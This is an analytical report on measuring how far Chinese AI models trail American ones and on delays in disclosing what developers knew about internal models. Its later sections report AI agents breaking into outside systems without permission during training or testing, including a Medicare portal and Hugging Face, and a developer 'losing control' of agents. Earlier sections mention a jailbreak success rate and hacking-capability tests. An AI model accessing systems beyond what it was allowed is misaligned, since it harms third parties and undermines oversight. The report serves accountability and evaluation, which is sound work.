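Rush Doshi, one of the experts whose views Froman collected, described two schools of thought about the chips. Some thought DeepSeek had relied on advanced chips that American export controls barred from China, and could not admit it. Others thought it had got around the controls or found ways to manage with fewer chips, and probably both.

People in these arguments often confused the number of chips DeepSeek owned with the number it used for one training run, which the V3 report gave as 2,048. DeepSeek could have owned many times that number, used them for research and for serving customers, and still have reported the training run honestly. Finding a large hidden stock would show that the export controls had leaked and that DeepSeek's total spending was higher than people thought, but not that the reported training cost of $5.576 million was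 false.

In June 2025 The Japan Times reported that a senior American official had accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in South-East Asia to obtain restricted chips. The newspaper also described a growing conviction in Washington that the capabilities behind the company's rise "may have been exaggerated" and had relied heavily on American technology. The official's accusation concerned attempts, so it does not establish how many chips DeepSeek obtained.

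The claim about American technology is partly true. DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips, and in the *Nature* supplement it acknowledged that the web pages it trained V3 on contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It said it had not included them deliberately. Relying on American technology makes R1 less impressive as an independent achievement but does not change what the model can do, just as copying an American design did not stop the Soviet bomb from working in 1949.

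Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took DeepSeek's work more seriously. He concluded in a March 2025 paper that the technical innovations were real, and that American laboratories had found some of them independently but others were "genuinely new". Lim (2025) summarises the paper in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.*

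### What the government's own test found

The American government published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including private tests it had built with universities and other agencies.

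NIST reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

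NIST published more detailed scores in a later evaluation of another Chinese model. The table shows some of them alongside the scores DeepSeek had reported for R1.

| Benchmark (% correct) | R1, by DeepSeek | R1, by CAISI | V3.1 | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.0 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
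| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 49.2 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | – | 16.7 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | – | 58.3 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

CAISI scored R1 slightly higher than DeepSeek had on science and general knowledge, so DeepSeek had not exaggerated those results. On fixing software, CAISI's score was about half of DeepSeek's. The two used different procedures, however, and NIST noted in a 2026 evaluation that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text allowed. DeepSeek had also admitted training R1 on very little software engineering. R1 was probably weaker at practical work than its headline scores suggested, but the discrepancy is not good evidence that DeepSeek lied.

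Lutnick's "far behind" is true of hacking, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on science and competition mathematics. The "over 20%" is a relative figure. On SWE-bench Verified, the best American model solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a lead of 12 percentage points. On Cybench, it solved 84% more.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse. A common technique for bypassing safeguards got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These are serious product flaws, but they do not show that DeepSeek was a slow or weak developer.

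The evaluation cannot show what officials should have believed in January, because CAISI did not test o1, the American model R1 was competing with at the time. DeepSeek did compare the two, but used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Even in DeepSeek's comparison, R1 had not overtaken o1 in every area. It was level on the high-school mathematics competition (79.8% to 79.2%), behind on graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%) and well behind on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%).

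### An intelligence failure or a misread trend

Fist thought the popular comparison with Sputnik was "technically misleading". He judged DeepSeek's best work to be on par with American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the leaders. Others could give very different figures for the lag, depending on what they compared.

| Comparison | Counted from | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview and o1-preview | Public release | 2 months |
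| R1 and OpenAI's first reasoning model | OpenAI's briefing of officials | 5 months |
| V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | End of Claude's training | About 8 months |

Counting from public release gives the shortest lag because it leaves out the time a company spends testing and using a model before release. Fist's figure accounts for some of that time, but it is for V3, not R1. It understates how quickly DeepSeek caught up in reasoning, since no American company had released a reasoning model by mid-2024.

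Those who see R1 as an intelligence failure note that the government was surprised by a capability DeepSeek had advertised, and took eight months to publish a test of a model it could have downloaded on the first day. Others, who see a misread trend, reply that R1 arrived about when OpenAI had said a competitor would, and that its low cost continued a long decline. Fist held both views, and both are largely right, because R1 could arrive about when predicted and still surprise people who weren't following the predictions.

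The two readings differ more on how strong China was. Zegart recalled that before R1, people in Washington thought the United States was "really far ahead" in language models, which underestimated China. In late January many investors made the opposite mistake and treated the cost of one training run as proof that a Chinese company did not need the vast investment American firms were making. Allen thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very aggressive export controls. Months before R1 appeared, OpenAI had given some officials a shorter estimate of its own lead.

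## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones in 2026

CAISI took eight months to evaluate DeepSeek R1 but was much faster with DeepSeek's V4 model, publishing its evaluation on 1 May 2026 after DeepSeek previewed the model in April. By September, several other organisations had also estimated how far Chinese models trailed American ones, but their estimates differed.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months but covered only hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Outsiders can use closed models only through services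 the developer controls. Stanford University's annual AI Index measured the gap in scores rather than time, and reported 2.7%.

| Estimate | What it compares | Tasks | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best publicly released American models | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | One statistical scale for 35 models and 16 benchmarks |
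| UK AISI: 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | 70 short hacking tasks, plus attacks on simulated networks | Find the earlier model with the most similar results |
| Epoch AI: about 4 months | Open-weight models with closed ones | General capability | An index that combines many benchmarks |
| Stanford: 2.7% | The top American model with the top Chinese one | Probably users' votes on Chatbot Arena, as in its 2025 edition | Difference between two scores |

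Unlike the others, Epoch measured the gap between open and closed models. This is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for the gap between the two countries, because most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, got a similar figure of 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task can be, measured by how long it takes a human, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla found that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year.

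The percentage is the hardest of the four to interpret. Chatbot Arena turns users' votes into ratings, and the top models score around 1,500. If Stanford used those ratings again, 2.7% is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

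### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare students and exam questions. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and the chance rises towards 100% the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI records which tasks each model solved, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It gives its five subject areas equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its area, so a benchmark with hundreds of questions does not outweigh one with 30 in the same area.

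CAISI then converts the abilities to a point scale, on which 200 more points means about three times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds of solving a task (3^2.3). In a later report, CAISI described the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which gives a ratio of 14. Both descriptions are rounded, so the ratio is roughly 13.

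If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 20% of the time, its odds of success are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 13 gives 13 to 4, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 76% of the time. The same gap in points changes success rates by very different amounts on easy and hard tasks.

| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 41% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 93% |
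| 90% | 99% |

Models of very different ability get nearly the same scores on easy tests. CAISI's three mathematics competitions were almost that easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each, and even GPT-5.4 mini, a small model with an overall score of only 749, got at least 90%.

The factor of 13 also applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to a benchmark's average. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, the two models averaged 32% and 71%, which is only about a fivefold difference in odds. Both figures can be right, because averaging over tasks of different difficulty can shrink the ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepSeek's model solves half the tasks in a test 2% of the time and the other half 62% of the time, for an average of 32%. A rival with 13 times the odds on every task would solve them 21% and 96% of the time, for an average of 58%, which is only about three times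 the odds of DeepSeek's average.

To convert points into months, CAISI looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. American models had gained about 460 points since then, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of tasks and of comparison can explain why one organisation puts the gap at eight months and another at four, but chance variation in the results is too small to do so.

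Scoring models on a single scale also assumes that the same tasks are hard for all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at mathematics and much worse at hacking, so its score of 800 averages over these differences. An evaluator who gave more weight to mathematics would have found a shorter lag.

### DeepSeek's own scores

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own results partly support this.

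| Benchmark (% correct, by CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
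| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in the first three rows. In the last three, which DeepSeek's report did not include, it is 14 to 17 points behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA, partly to check that it was running the model properly, so DeepSeek does not seem to have exaggerated its scores. It reported tests on which its model did well. Whether V4 Pro was two or eight months behind depended mainly on which tests a reader looked at.

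### Objections to CAISI's figure

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart showed American models pulling away, while an index from Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks models, showed a fairly steady gap. CAISI's text claims less than its chart seems to show, saying only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months. The gap in points can widen while the lead stays at eight months, because if American models start to improve faster, they will gain more points in that time.

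The suspicion of bias is reasonable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and NIST announced the 2025 results by saying that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". But in 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was more resistant to some attacks than other open-weight models. These findings are good evidence against crude bias, though an evaluator's sympathies can still influence which tests it builds.

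Outsiders also cannot check CAISI's unpublished tests. PortBench is private, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are available only to a few organisations. CAISI uses such tests because developers may have trained their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the scores. It says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Secrecy explains only part of the gap, because DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. That score is a little less certain than the others, since CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

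The choice of comparison model matters most for cost. CAISI excluded American models that were clearly weaker than DeepSeek V4 Pro or clearly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than that model. UK AISI compared DeepSeek's model with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skills, and found that DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task while Claude cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. The two bodies used different tasks, but their results probably differ mostly because CAISI chose a cheap model for comparison and UK AISI chose an expensive one.

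### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed these American models by about six months overall and four months in hacking. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

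Z.ai had claimed more, placing the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% against 87% for Opus 4.8. On the private PortBench it scored 42% against 61%, and was also well below the older Opus 4.6. Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another public coding test, were much closer to Z.ai's claim. In the results Mozilla used, GLM-5.2 was within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points behind Opus 4.8.

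CAISI estimated the Chinese lag at eight months in April and six in June, but the two estimates are not directly comparable because it changed its tests in between. In June it left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5, and added a new hacking benchmark. On PortBench, which it used both times, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Small choices by the evaluator can also matter. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended for mathematics questions, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The leading models were mostly within two or three points of each other on these tests, so an evaluator who ignored the recommendation could have made GLM-5.2 look clearly inferior.

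UK AISI tested the same two Chinese models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

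UK AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack unaided. The best known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore trailed by more than seven months on this test, which is outside the institute's headline range. The institute gives the networks less weight because it has only a few. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

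All of these lags are calculated as of a Chinese model's release date, when the gap is smallest. If Chinese developers released a leading model every four months, and each was four months behind at release, the best Chinese model would be eight months behind just before the next release. The lag would average six months over time, even though every published evaluation would put it at four.

### Kimi K3

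A month after GLM-5.2 came out, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the model surprised Silicon Valley and that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for general intelligence.

The American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published preliminary results a week after its release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards exploiting them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

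| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control (of 41) | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The institutes called these results preliminary because they ran only a few tests, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts, while the American models succeeded in about half of theirs. A model with a true success rate of 7% would have only about a one in 20 chance of failing all 41 times. Smaller differences are less reliable. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on the same benchmark earlier that month.

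The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use those versions, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so an ordinary user might find the gap smaller than these scores imply. Kimi K3 completed one attack, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. However, The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

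### Results since September

No later government evaluation of a Chinese model appears to be public. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Private measurements have continued and disagree even more than the earlier ones.

In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence reported the smallest gap yet. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* says DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May.

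Two months later the gap looked very large. Qi (祁, 2026) noted in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47. Artificial Analysis had revised its index at the end of October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished tests. Qi wrote that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the previous version.

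Rankings can also change even when the tests stay the same. Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth in September because American companies released newer models. Even so, the revision of the Artificial Analysis index helps CAISI's case. The Decoder had used the index as independent evidence against CAISI, but once it included more unpublished and practical tests, it also showed a large American lead. Qi, an AI entrepreneur writing for Chinese readers, thought the revision reasonable and suspected that the older tests had hidden a gap.

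*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Epoch put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. This gap is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's growth rates, which implied that open models would steadily catch up.

A Chinese model still came first in one test that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how A Security, an Israeli company, planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. Each application environment contained 14 flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of them (93%) in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 12 (86%). The test included no Anthropic models, and A Security ran every model inside its own product. The result suggests that cheap Chinese models are good enough for some commercial security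 work, but it shows little about the best American ones.

### How much came from distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a rival's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering independently how to get good answers.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in an advisory that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint congressional report that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities taken this way.

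Benchmarks cannot show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from training on American models' answers. A model that learned to fix software from Claude's answers can get the same score as one that learned independently. Measuring the difference would require training the same model twice, with and without the American answers, and only the Chinese developers could do that. It is also unclear which models count as independently trained, since a developer can collect such answers by accident, as DeepSeek said it had for V3.

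The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor hacking results. This makes some sense, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, so a developer who copied their answers would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking, which would produce the same scores.

The source of a model's abilities matters more for forecasting than for judging what it can do now. If Chinese developers depend heavily on answers from American models, they should fall further behind when American companies block their access. The gap seemed to widen in the autumn, but there are several possible reasons. Ahmed mentions export controls on chips as well as the measures against distillation. Qi emphasises that American companies are using their own AI models to speed up research. Artificial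 Analysis also changed its tests, so nobody can yet say how much of the widening came from any one of these causes.

### What public tests do not reach

Public tests leave out unreleased models, which can distort the measured lag. If American companies hold a finished model back for three months and Chinese companies for one, a lag of eight months between releases means a lag of ten months between finished models. If Chinese companies wait longer, the real lag is shorter than it looks.

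A benchmark also measures a single copy of a model, not how many copies a country can run. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for it needs at least 64 specialised chips. The number of copies China can run therefore depends heavily on its total stock of such chips, for which there is no reliable public count. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is limited by its supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of limited use without the chips.

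Military use is even harder to see from outside. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presents a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report put the Chinese lag at 3 to 12 months. According to the Chinese summary, leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but energy use and slow responses had kept the armed forces from deploying them widely. The summary supports the first claim with scores on a software engineering benchmark, where Chinese models were 5 to 10 percentage points behind. These scores are weak evidence about military planning and no evidence about what the armed forces have installed. The congressional report of November has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified.

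## What AI companies knew about their models before outsiders did

Evaluators who compare American and Chinese models usually have to wait for a release, but developers can judge their own models much earlier. A company saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, and tests them throughout training. Some employees then use the finished model while others test its safeguards, and a few outside testers may get access shortly before customers do. For weeks or months before the release, only the company and the people it chooses to tell can judge what this internal model can do.

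### Three internal models

METR, whose task lengths Mozilla used, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the month news of the model leaked. It added the result to its public chart on 8 May, at least five weeks later.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR could therefore examine the best unreleased models from all four companies, which none of the companies could do. It published its findings on 19 May, about nine weeks after the period ended.

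OpenAI gave some public warning about GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its own safety rules. OpenAI confirmed that level in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Rivals and most governments had 27 days' notice that Astra might be dangerous, but nothing to test. Britain's AI Security Institute did test a version before release, and reported results on 28 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so ordinary customers still could not check OpenAI's claim.

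On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was also based on this model's work. Outsiders can check the proofs, many of them by computer, but they cannot tell from the manuscripts alone how often the model failed or how much computing it used. A model that produced the manuscripts in 1,000 attempts would be far more capable than one that needed a million.

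### When models reached outside systems

Incidents also provide evidence about internal models. In 2026 several models got into other organisations' computers without permission during training or testing. Most outsiders learned in late September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal. Had they known in June, they would have had good reason to raise their estimate of OpenAI's hacking capability.

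| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim or government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By late July | – | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | Google says it told them, but gives no date | 18 September |
| OpenAI agents, a dormant German wiki site | Spring | – | – | Early September |
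| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September (OpenAI sent its email on 10 September) | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |

A dash in the table means that the sources give no date. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* covers Google's. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* covers the wiki episode. Most of the dates for Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models, come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's announcement.

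A long delay can mean that a company kept quiet or that it did not know, and in the Medicare case it meant both. The portal published statistics from Australia's public health insurance system, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

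| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | Nobody new; OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, went unread |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and two cybersecurity offices |
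| 24 September | The public |

The email came 83 days after the breach by either country's dates. The Australian government counted 84 because it used the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. OpenAI took up to 54 of those 83 days to notice the breach and, less excusably, at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia.

### Where the information stopped

OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company had held the evidence since June, but nobody had recognised it. OpenAI was also slow to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, doing so four days after Hugging Face announced it.

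It is less clear whether OpenAI's teams failed to tell one another what they knew. On 16 September, six days after its security team had emailed Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The six case reports released with it did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* offers a simpler explanation than poor communication, which is that OpenAI handles incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", while the six reports had come through faster tracks.

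Google apparently went about two months without knowing the most important result of a Gemini test it had paid for. Its contractor Irregular, an Israeli security company, was testing the model in May when it got into three real companies' systems. Irregular told Google in late July, after learning that OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report.

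Irregular was also testing models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it has confirmed that breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. Anthropic's began in April. If someone had noticed the first one and warned Irregular's other clients, Google might have avoided its breaches in May. The developers compete and had little reason to share information about failed tests, so Irregular was best placed to combine the evidence.

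Some of the Medicare delay was the Australian government's fault. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but it and Services Australia did not discuss the technical details until 22 September, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026).

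Outsiders also found incidents that the companies had not announced. Reuters revealed the wiki episode, and OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after third parties had reported it. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, identified three more episodes from May and June. Diario TI reports that these were attempts to find weaknesses, with no evidence of a successful break-in, and that Transluce tied only two of them directly to agents attributed to OpenAI.

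### Reasons for keeping quiet

The best reason companies have given for withholding information is security. If a company describes a weakness in a system before the system's owner has repaired it, criminals can use it too. This justifies delaying publication, but not failing to tell the owner. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a criminal had a 1% chance each day of finding the weakness in the Medicare portal. Over the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email to Services Australia, the chance would have been about 25%.

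An unfinished investigation is a reasonable excuse for delaying disclosure by a few days or weeks, especially when a company has billions of runs to search. A company that reported every suspicious log entry would also send governments too many false alarms. But OpenAI has since promised to publish even when it has not fully explained the behaviour. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, it called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". One of the six cases it released that day dated from October 2025, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported, so the public had waited 11 months to learn of it.

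Anthropic cites commercial secrecy as well as security. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. This is a fair reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one to withhold the fact that a model broke into a company, because that fact reveals little about how the developer trained the model.

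OpenAI and Google also argued that some incidents were too minor to announce. OpenAI said the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said its safety checks had worked as intended and that Gemini had stopped by itself in each case. That may be true, but the incidents still showed that Gemini could break in. Anthropic and Google had both heard from Irregular by late July. Anthropic published within days, while Google confirmed its breaches about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. The need to investigate cannot explain most of that difference.

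One argument for earlier notice is that problems can arise well before a model is finished. The British safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the most serious risks come from a company's own use of a model, often long before release. An evaluator who arrives in the last weeks may find nothing wrong with the final version and never learn what earlier versions did.

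### What the law requires

California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a public body, and New York will require this from January 2027.

| Law | In force from | Deadline for a report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
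| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| The European Union's AI Act | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |

These deadlines are much shorter than the delays of 2026, but they might not have applied. California's rule mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so the rule probably would not have covered it. The European law largely exempts research on a model before it reaches the market, so it may not cover an incident involving an internal model.

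Another California rule addresses internal models more directly. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. The state can keep these summaries confidential, so rivals and the public may not learn what officials do.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive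 and transparent effort to address the problem, including a technical report and an independent one, and that every major laboratory faced it too. No court has tested the claims. If the figure of 80 is right, the table above covers only a small part of the incidents OpenAI knows about.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said his company would do the same. On 29 September both companies and others signed a voluntary White House accord that committed them to using outside auditors or evaluators.

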